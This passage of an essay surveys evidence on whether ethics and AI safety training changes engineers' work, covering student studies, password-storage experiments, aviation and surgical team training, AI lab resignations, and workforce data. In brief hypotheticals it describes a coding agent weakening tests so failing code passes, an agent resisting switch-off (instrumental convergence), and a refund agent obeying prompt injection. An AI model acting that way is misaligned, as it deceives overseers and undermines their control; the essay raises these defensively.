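The first trial compared the answers of 67 students who had taken a technology ethics course in spring 2023 with those of 315 similar students who hadn't. The course included role-playing exercises meant to teach students to anticipate harm. On a scale of 1 to 7, its students rated the moral importance of the situations at 5.8, compared with 5.2 in the other group. They also used words such as "fairness" and "bias" more often in their own answers. But Foster-Hanson and colleagues found no significant difference in moral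 awareness when the descriptions left the concerns out, so they could not show that the course had improved foresight.

The trial was also too weak to show that the course had failed. The researchers had planned to compare students' answers before and after the course, but only 33 students from the course completed both surveys, so the researchers used only the later answers. The students who chose the course may also have been more alert to ethics from the start. Counting ethical words is a crude measure too, since a student can write "bias" without knowing whom a product would harm. A better method would have graders count specific, plausible harms without knowing which students had taken the course.

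Students from the ethics course believed more strongly than the others that developers put their own careers first. They may be right, but this result should worry teachers because a graduate who expects colleagues not to care may be slower to speak up.

### Do engineering students stop caring?

The best-known study of engineering students over time found that they became less concerned about public welfare. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014) used surveys of 326 students from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Just over half attended MIT, and the rest attended the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Smith College (a women's college) or Olin (which teaches only engineering).

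Cech tracked four beliefs about public welfare. Three were about how much a successful career depends on professional and ethical responsibilities, understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. The fourth, "social consciousness", combined how important students personally found improving society, being active in their community, promoting racial understanding and helping people in need.

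Students' concern for public welfare fell during the degree, with average social consciousness dropping from 2.94 to 2.74 on a four-point scale. Cech's *Trained to Disengage?* (2010), an earlier analysis of 245 students from the same colleges, reports declines in two of the other beliefs between the first and third years. The importance students gave to professional and ethical responsibilities fell from 4.31 to 4.19 out of 5, and the importance they gave to understanding technology's consequences fell much further, from 4.39 to 3.94. The second decline is more troubling for AI safety, because a designer who doesn't think about consequences has no reason to look for hazards.

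The concern did not return among graduates who took engineering jobs, according to UNC Charlotte's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, a summary of the study. These graduates were still early in their careers, so the study can't show whether responsibility for a real product changes people later.

Cech blames a "culture of disengagement" in engineering, in which students learn to treat social questions as irrelevant to "real" engineering, to value technical skills above social ones, and to believe that success depends only on talent and effort. As evidence, she shows that students who saw their programme as stressing ethical and social issues tended to care more about public welfare later. In *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013), she said that a single ethics class separate from the technical ones "may be part of the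 problem", which is also an argument for embedded modules.

A later study did not find the same decline. In *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (2024), Howland, Jesiek and colleagues surveyed students at Arizona State, Brigham Young, Colorado School of Mines and Purdue in semesters 1, 5 and 8, between 2015 and 2019. They recreated Cech's measure of social consciousness using four questions very similar to hers. Their students scored 2.97 in semester 1, almost the same as Cech's students, and 2.95 in semester 8.

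Their other results were mostly flat or slightly encouraging. Average scores on eight questions about engineering ethics rose from 5.6 to 5.9. Students became no more inclined to excuse bad behaviour, for example by blaming the group or the victim. When asked to rate seven considerations in engineering, they put health and safety first every time and social considerations last. By the end, more of them believed that responsibility for risky uses of a new technology doesn't fall entirely on users, which is a useful belief for anyone who will design AI systems.

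Interviews suggest how both studies could be partly right. For *Using Reflexive Principlism to Investigate Longitudinal Changes in Engineering Students' Perceptions* (2024), Claussen, Stepback and colleagues interviewed 33 students from the same project in their first and fourth years. The students had become better at weighing ethical principles against each other, but they talked mostly about avoiding harm and much less about justice or people's right to decide for themselves. The paper also cites a study based on yearly interviews with 21 students over four years. Those students came to agree on basic duties such as safety but tended to become less concerned about disadvantaged people, and some put more weight on loyalty to their company.

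Concern for safety may therefore survive an engineering degree better than broader social concern does. That would help AI safety teachers, but only with harms that students recognise as safety problems. Students would probably include a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but they might see an agent that turns down honest customers as someone else's responsibility.

### Other explanations for the decline

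Neither study included students from other subjects, such as history or biology, at the same colleges, so the change might reflect young people losing some idealism between 18 and 22, whatever they study. In *Trained to Disengage?*, Cech argues that friends, campus life and growing up can't account for the whole change, because it was related to how much each student's programme stressed ethics.

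Her argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on students' own ratings of their programmes. A student who already cares about ethics may notice it more in lectures, so the rating could reflect that existing concern as much as what the programme taught. The comparison between colleges also weakens her argument. According to UNC Charlotte's summary, the four schools differed in how strongly they stressed such issues, but their students' beliefs differed little.

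The later study is better evidence against a general slide into cynicism, because students at its four universities did not become more cynical by these measures. National events may have kept their concern from falling, however. The study covered the 2016 presidential election and a period of intense debate about race in the United States, and students became more interested in promoting racial understanding. Interest in racial understanding is one of only four questions in the measure of social consciousness. Cech's students had started college in 2003, long before these events.

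Howland and colleagues cite research from 2000 that found engineering students less committed to social action than students in other fields. Engineering may attract less committed people, but that can't explain why the same people cared less four years later.

Selection could have hidden a decline in the later study, though. Of the 757 students who answered the first survey, only 226 answered all three. Their first answers resembled everyone else's, but students who were losing interest in ethics may have been less willing to keep answering half-hour surveys about it. All the students were also volunteers.

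Another possibility is that Cech's students became more realistic. Three of the four beliefs were about what makes a successful career. A third-year student who has done an internship may have noticed that employers reward other things, and might rate these beliefs lower without caring any less. This can't explain the fall in social consciousness, which was measured with questions about what mattered to the students personally.

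The decline among Cech's students was probably real, but nobody has shown that engineering courses caused most of it or that such a decline is typical. In the later study, students' concern held steady, but they gained only a third of a point on an eight-question ethics test over a whole degree, so steady concern doesn't show that universities are teaching much.

### What working engineers remember

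Researchers can also study whether lessons last by asking working engineers what training they had. Cech and Finelli (2024), in *Learning to prioritize the public good*, surveyed a representative sample of practising American engineers. Those whose engineering classes had taught them about their responsibility for public welfare understood it better than other engineers. They were also more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have taken action over something that concerned them. Training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college made comparatively little difference.

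In Michigan Engineering's *Educating people-first engineers* (2024), Cech says that undergraduate engineering programmes had given only about a third of employed engineers the kind of training that seemed to matter.

An earlier pilot gives some idea of how trained engineers might differ. In *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Finelli, Goldenkoff and Davis (2022) randomly gave each of 120 engineers one of four ethical dilemmas. Those who remembered training from their degree felt better prepared and were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting it, or to expect colleagues to respect them less for doing so.

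This is the most hopeful evidence that a lesson can last into working life, but it relies on engineers' memories of their training. An engineer who cares about public welfare may remember a lecture that an indifferent classmate has forgotten, and may have chosen more classes on the subject. Researchers randomly assigned the dilemma each of the 120 engineers read, but not who had been trained. In the test of the ACM's code of ethics, researchers randomly assigned who would see the code.

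The weak results for workplace training count somewhat against the memory explanation. If engineers who cared more remembered all their training better, workplace training should have shown a similar link. But employers often make training compulsory, while students can choose some of their classes, so the engineers who remember classroom training may still have been more interested from the start.

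Students' ideas of what engineering is are hard to change, even in a degree built around public welfare. Researchers interviewed 26 students and observed classes and events at two such programmes. Students struggled to defend their identity as engineers, justify the value of non-technical work, and deal with questions that had no clear answer.

In interviews with 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering, most were deeply concerned about the ethical and public welfare issues AI raises, and a majority felt unprepared to handle them at work. Most were eager for more teaching on them, although some shared the apathy they saw in their programme.

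A stronger study would randomly assign some sections of a large course to receive a safety module, then test all the students on unfamiliar systems several years later. None of the studies described here did this. Howland and colleagues have begun surveying their former students again now that most have finished their undergraduate degrees, which should show whether the students' concern for the public lasts through their first years of work.

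## Whether training changes what engineers do at work

No published study appears to have followed people from an AI safety course into their jobs and compared the systems they build with those of untrained colleagues. Even in engineering ethics, a much older subject, Claussen, Jesiek and colleagues found very few studies of how graduates' views change once they start work (*Early Career Engineers’ Views of Ethics and Social Responsibility*), even though views are easier to measure than designs. The closest evidence comes from experiments with software developers and from safety training in aviation and hospitals. It suggests that developers often leave out safeguards they could have added because nobody asked for them, and that training has more effect when the employer builds it into the job.

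### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant to guide decisions about software. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them all to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They told a random half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code.

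Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each briefly describing a dilemma at work, and for each chose between two actions or answered "unsure". The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the answers, among students or professionals.

In some of the dilemmas, the code of ethics could have changed few answers. For example, 59 of the 63 students said they would stay late at the office rather than take the company's data home. A harder vignette resembled Dieselgate, the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to limit their pollution only when they detected an official test. Twelve students (19 per cent) and 42 professionals (40 per cent) said they would write the test-evading software. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

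When the researchers asked whether any vignette had reminded participants of a news story, 19 students mentioned Dieselgate. None of those 19 would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may choose better when they can connect a decision to a well-known disaster. But the researchers did not randomly assign who knew the story, so there are other possible explanations. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may have recognised the scandal and guessed which answer looked good. A lecturer could test the idea by telling a random half of a class about Dieselgate a few weeks before giving everyone the vignette.

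The main result is a good reason not to count handing out a code of ethics as training, but it doesn't show that ethics courses fail, because reading a page is much less than taking a course. The sample was also small enough to miss a modest effect, and the comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics.

### When nobody asks for security

McNamara and colleagues measured what people said they would do, while a series of experiments on password storage measured the code developers wrote. A well-designed website stores a hash of each user's password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to run but hard to reverse. Before hashing, the website adds some random text, called a salt, to each password so that two people with the same password get different hashes.

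In laboratory studies in 2017 and 2018, Alena Naiakshina and her colleagues at the University of Bonn had 40 computer science students program the registration page of a social network. They asked half of the students to store passwords securely and didn't mention security to the rest. Of the 28 students who handed in insecure code, 15 said they would have done it properly for a real employer.

To check this excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to write the registration page of a photo-sharing site, and excluded one who suspected a study. If a freelancer sent code that left passwords in plain text, the "client" wrote back asking for secure storage. The numbers who stored passwords securely were as follows:

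| Group | Asked for security at the start | Not asked at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Freelancers, first version | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers, final version | 14 of 21 | 14 of 21 |

The freelancers who were not told about security at first did much worse, but they caught up after one short message. Most had therefore already been able to add some protection, or to find out how. Freelancers who got the message took a median of about three hours to act on it. One replied that it was "a piece of cake" and finished in ten minutes.

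A third of each group never stored passwords securely, and teaching might have helped them. Some used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. Even outdated hashes with no salt counted as secure. Asking for security made developers try, but it didn't give them the skill to do it well. Of the 18 freelancers who got the follow-up message, four ended with 6 points out of 7 for security, eight with 1 or 2, and six with none. The client accepted all of this work because the researchers had decided to act like a customer who knows little about security and is satisfied if the password looks scrambled.

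The study also gives a reason to distrust surveys that ask engineers about their own behavior. Thirty freelancers said they stored passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first submitted an insecure version. In Cech and Finelli's survey, working engineers with classroom training reported acting on their concerns more often, but this finding also relies on self-reports.

By analogy, a manager might ask for a refund agent that cuts waiting times and never mention prompt injection. An engineer who scored full marks on prompt injection at university could still build an agent that pays refunds to attackers. A safety course could prepare students for this by adapting the Princeton test of foresight so that they build the product instead of only commenting on a description of it.

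### Security courses and safer tools

Few trials seem to have trained developers and then counted the flaws in the code they wrote at work. Programming contests are a partial substitute. Votipka and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make*, examined 94 programs from a contest in which teams tried to write secure software and then attacked one another's. Many contestants had taken online courses in security, and all of them knew that security would count, but 78 per cent of the programs had a vulnerability caused by misunderstanding a security concept, and 21 per cent had one caused by a simple slip. There was no group of untrained contestants for comparison, so the courses may have helped, though not enough to prevent these mistakes.

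Changing the tools can work better than relying on memory. In the student experiments, half the participants used Spring, a programming framework with a ready-made, high-quality function for storing passwords. Among the students who added any security, all but one of the Spring users scored 6 out of 7, while those who had to put the protection together themselves scored from 2 to 6. Among the freelancers, those who chose the hashing method bcrypt got a salt automatically. Of 17 who used hash functions without automatic salting, only three added a salt, and only one of those salts was random.

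Advice also helps when it arrives at the right moment. Naiakshina and colleagues describe an experiment by Gorski and colleagues with 53 users of GitHub, a website for sharing code. When a programming library warned developers about insecure code and suggested a fix, 73 per cent of those who saw the warning improved their code. A lecture three years earlier can't be as well timed. But whoever writes the warning and chooses the safe default needs to understand the danger. Teaching a few people who build widely used tools may therefore protect more users than teaching the same number of ordinary programmers.

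### What pilots and surgeons learned

Aviation has decades of experience training people to act on what they know. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a foggy runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. As one began its take-off, its flight engineer asked whether the other was clear of the runway. The captain said yes and carried on, and the engineer, who had correctly suspected the danger, had no effective way to stop him.

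After several such accidents, airlines introduced crew resource management, training in which junior crew practise challenging a decision and captains practise listening. *Team Training in the Skies* (Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of this training using Kirkpatrick's four levels. Crews generally liked the training, learned from it and behaved more as they had been taught. The review couldn't establish whether flights became safer, partly because accidents are rare.

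Deaths after surgery are common enough for researchers to measure whether they fall after training. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010) covered 108 hospitals run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Surgical teams prepared for two months, attended a one-day session together, and had a year of quarterly coaching. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to hold short checklist-based briefings before operations. Deaths fell from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations in the 74 hospitals that had the training, and from 15 to 14 in the 34 that hadn't yet had it.

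Deaths therefore fell by about two more per 1,000 operations in the trained hospitals than in the comparison group. The study did not assign hospitals at random, and the trained ones started with more deaths, so they may have had more room to improve. Still, deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, as one would expect if the training worked. This is evidence at Kirkpatrick's fourth level, which no AI safety course has.

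Checklists introduced without much training have a less impressive record. Haynes and colleagues (2009) studied eight hospitals around the world and found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when teams began using a safety checklist. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted surgical checklists, deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change small enough to be chance (Urbach and colleagues, 2014). One plausible explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

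The successful hospital programme is more direct evidence for training AI teams at work than for teaching undergraduates. Whole hospital teams trained together, including the surgeons who could overrule everyone else. Their employer paid for the time and coached them for a year, and they could use what they learned at their next operation. A university student learns about prompt injection without their future colleagues, perhaps years before building an agent, and then joins a team whose manager may never have heard of it.

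### Time, money and authority

The freelancers who left security out said they had concentrated on making the page work, found the task complicated or lacked time. One asked for another €20 to add protection. When the job offer mentioned security and paid €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted it, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't mention security. At €200, 14 of 20 accepted the offer that mentioned security. Higher pay didn't significantly improve the code, but the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

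Many also thought that security was the client's responsibility. One wrote that he had looked for encryption in the requirements and couldn't find it. Another asked the client whether to protect the passwords, but didn't wait for a reply before handing in a version that stored them in plain text. An employee with a launch date may behave similarly, especially if her manager tracks the features she finishes but not the refunds she prevents.

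Sometimes an engineer sees the danger but someone more senior wants to continue. McNamara and colleagues note that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the emissions software but didn't take their concerns to the authorities. The company had paid $30 billion by 2017, and researchers estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States alone. As with the Ford Pinto, more technical teaching probably wouldn't have helped, but a course on how to report a danger outside the company, including the legal protections and personal risks, might have.

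### Can education withstand a race?

Critics of the education proposal can go further and argue that company incentives will outweigh whatever engineers have learned. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

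A company can skip a safety test even when nobody there is wicked or ignorant. Suppose the test delays a product by 30 days, each day of delay costs the company $1 million in sales, and an untested product has a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that would cost the company $100 million. If the test would prevent the accident, it costs $30 million and saves an expected 0.1 × $100 million = $10 million. A company that cares only about money would skip the test, and explaining the risk to its engineers would not change the calculation.

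But if engineers who know how to design evaluations can run the same test in eight days, it costs $8 million, less than the $10 million it saves, so the company has a financial reason to run it. Education can't give the company a financial reason to prevent harm to other people. If the accident would also cost the public $500 million, a 30-day test would be well worth it for society, but the company would still lose money on it unless the law or its customers made it pay for the damage.

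David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in autumn 2026 offers evidence for both sides. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for handling dangerous capabilities and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He criticised the company for releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

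In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Robinson is quoted calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", and saying the company still falls short because it sprints from one launch to the next. That supports the critics, but he also wrote of the layered safeguards used in nuclear plants, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do". If he is right, the labs lack knowledge as well as time, and engineers who have studied safety engineering could bring some of that knowledge with them. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he wants planning that keeps an inevitable human error from leading to disaster. Hazard analysis is one method for working on this design problem.

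### Objecting, resigning and staying

The usual reply to the incentives argument is that companies depend on their engineers, and trained engineers can object, refuse, resign or change what their colleagues consider normal. AI companies also find it harder to replace their staff than most employers do. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in late 2023, pressure from employees and investors helped to bring him back within five days (Fortune, 2025). The staff clearly had power, but they used it to restore a chief executive in a dispute that appeared to stem partly from disagreements over safety, so employees with power won't necessarily push for caution.

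Engineers can object to a launch more easily when the company has already agreed to a test, because a failed test makes a stronger case than a bad feeling. Constantin reports that in the week Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new Astra model after it failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI still decided for itself whether to act on the results. A course can teach engineers how to design such tests.

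Resigning costs more. Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026, after four months there and two months before they would have vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His testimony is therefore a forecast about incentives from someone with inside experience, and it is hard to dismiss as self-interest because he gave up the shares. His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views within days, far more than an internal memo could get.

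Some employees criticise their company and stay. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. An employer that tolerates such statements makes it easier for junior staff to raise smaller problems, but the statements may also become a substitute for action if nothing changes afterwards.

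Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks safety-minded staff should quit the frontier AI labs. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he argues that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. He admits there are "real reasons to continue", above all access to information and resources that outsiders don't have. He also has a stake in the answer, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and the letter invites readers to join such work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

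Bengio's advice could backfire. If 20 people in a team of 100 would refuse to approve an unsafe launch and 15 of them leave, the other five make up only 6 per cent of the remaining team, down from 20, and the company may replace those who left with people who are less worried. But if all 20 stay and lose every argument, they protect nobody, and their presence may reassure the public. Whether an employee should leave depends on how often her objections change a decision, how good her likely replacement would be and what she would do elsewhere. Bengio doesn't estimate any of these in his letter, and outsiders can hardly do so.

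Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible, even if they expect the whole effort to get out of control. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic and left in February 2026, on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". These people worked on AI safety and knew far more about it than a new graduate will. Those who resigned aren't a fair sample of the staff, but their accounts make it hard to believe that awareness of the risks is enough to change what engineers do.

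Most engineers will never face this choice so dramatically. At the online shop, objecting might mean asking for two more days to test the refund agent, and a manager who has seen a clear demonstration of a false refund will often agree. The incentives argument is strongest at frontier labs in a close race. It is weaker at ordinary companies, where a safeguard may take a few hours and a failure would embarrass the company the next week. Ordinary companies also employ many more computing graduates.

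### When AI writes the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so engineers make fewer safety decisions while writing code themselves. An engineer who gives a coding agent a task is in roughly the position of the client in the password study. She describes what she wants, receives something that seems to work, and decides whether to accept it. If she doesn't know what a false approval looks like, she could accept a refund agent that obeys one, much as the client who knew little about security accepted Base64.

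In an early experiment, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues (2023) gave 47 participants several security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their instructions wrote more secure code. The assistant used an OpenAI model from 2022, far weaker than today's, and a current agent may well hash and salt passwords without being asked. But people could remain overconfident even as the code improves, because an assistant that is usually right gives them little reason to check.

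Better coding agents would make some lessons obsolete. A student hardly needs to memorise which hash functions are outdated if the agent always chooses a good one. But the agent can't infer from "build something that handles refunds" how much money the shop is willing to lose, or whether delaying an honest customer's refund is worse than paying a fraudulent one. It could suggest answers, probably sensible ones, but a person at the shop still has to choose, because the shop and its customers will bear the loss.

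Unless they delegate these decisions, engineers also decide whether the refund agent can issue payments or only request them, which data it can read, what test result would stop the launch, and who gets an alert when something goes wrong. They choose what the coding agent can access, too. If it can edit both the payment program and its tests, it could make a failing test pass by weakening the test. Giving it write access to only one of them prevents this, whatever the agent's reasons might be.

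Reviewing is harder to keep up. If a team's coding agents propose 60 changes a day and a careful review takes 15 minutes, reviewing them all takes 15 hours, so one engineer has to choose which to read. A hazard analysis would identify the four that affect payments or reports of dangerous products. She could review those in an hour and leave the rest to automatic tests and a second AI model. Without the analysis, she might spend that hour on whichever changes arrived first.

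The same arrangement lets one well-trained engineer influence far more code than before. She can write a standing instruction telling every coding agent in the company to keep customers' messages away from the program that makes payments, and add a test that blocks any change that breaks the rule. Unlike the clients in the password study, who had to remember to ask each freelancer, a company only has to ask once if somebody there knows what to ask for and has the authority to make it a rule.

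## Who becomes an AI engineer, and what they know about safety

A company can require a safeguard only if someone there knows which one to ask for. Whether that person ever took a safety course depends on how they came to build AI. No licence or standard degree defines an AI engineer, so most statistics count computing graduates, many of whom will never build an AI system. The most detailed figures come from the United States and Canada.

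### Computing and AI degrees

American universities awarded about 121,000 bachelor's degrees, 95,000 master's degrees and 6,000 doctorates in subjects related to AI software in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This broad category includes computer programming and applied mathematics, and very few universities record AI as a separate subject. The number of master's degrees had grown by 82 per cent in two years, and 67 per cent of the 2024 master's graduates were not US residents.

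The universities with the best-known safety courses produce few of these graduates. The University of Maryland Global Campus and Western Governors University, which teach mainly online, awarded the most bachelor's degrees in the category. Berkeley came third and UC San Diego ninth, and both have taught AI safety. Harvard and Stanford were not in the top ten.

Newer figures suggest that the boom is ending. The Computing Research Association surveys North American departments that grant doctorates in computing. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* gives these results for departments that reported in both years:

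| Degree | Awarded in 2024 | Awarded in 2025 | Change | Change in new students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 41,058 | 45,932 | +11.9% | +1.2% |
| Master's | 28,784 | 27,515 | −4.4% | −15.0% |
| Doctorate | 1,790 | 2,048 | +14.4% | −12.8% |

More students earned bachelor's degrees and doctorates because departments had admitted unusually large classes in the early 2020s. The Computing Research Association also reports that, in a smaller group of departments, the number of new students in computer science alone fell at every level, including by 12.9 per cent at bachelor's level. Some students may have chosen an AI degree instead, since AI majors are becoming more popular.

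The survey leaves out colleges without doctoral programmes, and its response rate among US institutions averages 73 per cent, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

### Where new doctors go

Doctoral graduates are a small group, but they have a large influence on frontier models. Stanford HAI counted 442 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry, academia or government in 2024. Industry hired 288 of them (65 per cent), academia 145 and government 9. In 2022, industry hired almost the same number of people, but they made up 77 per cent of the total. Nearly all the growth in hiring between the two years was in academia.

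That shift may already have reversed. The Computing Research Association knew the first jobs of 1,515 people who earned computing PhDs at American universities in 2025, but not those of another 578. Of the 1,515, 935 (62 per cent) went into industry and 488 (32 per cent) into academia. In the departments that report every year, industry's share rose from 55 per cent in 2024 to 61 per cent in 2025.

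Graduates who become professors also matter to the education proposal, because they will teach the next students. If they never learned about AI safety, a university that wants a safety course may have nobody to teach it.

### Fewer first jobs

Young people are finding it harder to get started in the field. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) puts unemployment among recent American graduates in computer science and computer engineering at about 7.1 per cent, compared with the New York Fed's early 2026 estimate of about 5.7 per cent for recent graduates of all subjects. Computing graduates who do find work are more likely than others to have jobs that usually require a degree. In New York Fed data for 2024, reproduced by the trade site Techstrong.it, 19 per cent of recent computer science graduates had jobs that don't, compared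 with 39 per cent across all subjects.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied the payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations, which include software development, and risen by about 10 per cent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them.

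Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for education levels. Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu looked at unemployment instead and found nothing unusual. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) gives their unemployment rate for graduates aged 22 to 25 as 7.3 per cent in summer 2026, compared with 6.3 per cent in 2022 and 7.8 per cent in 2024. Both results can be true, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in sales isn't unemployed.

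Demand looks stronger for experienced developers than for young ones. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American software job listings had risen 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20 per cent.

Weak entry-level hiring means that fewer newly trained graduates reach the teams that build AI. Those who are hired may have more responsibility than earlier graduates had. A professor at Tulane University told Hollingsworth and Forster that companies now want graduates who can go straight into middle management. One Tulane student sent out hundreds of applications before a civil engineering firm hired him to be "essentially an evangelist" for AI. A graduate in such a job may be the only person in the firm who has heard of prompt injection. Her colleagues are unlikely to overrule her on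 a technical safeguard, but they also won't catch her mistakes.

Tracy Camp, who heads the Computing Research Association, says employers also want people who can supervise AI tools without blindly accepting their output, and that these skills are more common among experienced workers. Students practise some of them when they test an agent and find that its polite, confident answer is wrong, so a good safety course might help a graduate get hired.

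### Other ways in

Many people learn to build AI outside a computing degree. In Stack Overflow's 2024 survey of software developers, about half said they had learned to code at school or university, while about four in five had used online resources. The respondents use Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, so they may be more inclined than most developers to teach themselves.

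Stanford HAI describes professional certificates, online courses and experience at work as common ways to learn AI skills. It also reports that the five AI engineering skills LinkedIn members in the United States added to their profiles fastest in 2025 were AI agents, AI productivity, AI strategy, Amazon Bedrock (a service for building on AI models) and the day-to-day running of large language models. None of the five is specifically about testing or safety, but an engineer may test her agents carefully without listing testing as a skill.

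AI engineers also come from other branches of engineering. American universities awarded about 96,000 bachelor's degrees in 2024 in subjects related to AI hardware, such as electrical and industrial engineering. Some of these graduates will move into AI software, though the figures don't show how many. They may know less about machine learning than computer scientists do, but an industrial engineer may already have done a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

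A plan that relies on computing degrees misses self-taught engineers, and it reaches electrical engineers only if their own departments also teach safety. Warnings and safe defaults in popular agent-building tools could reach both groups. Employers can also teach new staff directly. Georgia Tech found out what the telecoms company AT&T wanted and trained students for a month before their internships there. An employer could ask for such training to include safety testing.

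National plans have a similar gap, because companies hire across borders. AI skills appear on LinkedIn profiles in India at about three times the global average, and in the United States at twice the average. The OECD figures that Stanford HAI uses to compare computing graduates across countries don't include India or China.

### What AI experts know about safety

Even people who publish research on machine learning often know little about the ideas behind AI safety. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field invited 1,090 people by email, and about 10 per cent replied. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge, England, that also funded the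 study.

Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety. These percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, so some respondents probably didn't state their job. If so, about 14 respondents worked in industry and only 8 in AI safety.

Respondents rated how well they knew four safety concepts:

| Concept | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
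|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, because they help with almost any goal. The shop's agent can't close complaints if someone has switched it off. A far more capable agent trained on the same score might therefore resist being switched off, and so might one trained to solve complaints properly. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

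The survey's abstract says 21 per cent of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results show that this was the share who knew it well or fairly well. People can also have considered an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63 per cent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, 51 per cent agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control. Specialists don't know every term in their own field either. For each of two standard machine learning concepts, more than 40 per cent of respondents had at most heard of it.

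About 77 per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. But 43 per cent thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions about catastrophic risks, at least 20 per cent held both views (77 + 43 − 100). These views are compatible, because a danger can deserve researchers' attention even if other people exaggerate it.

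### Does knowledge make experts more concerned?

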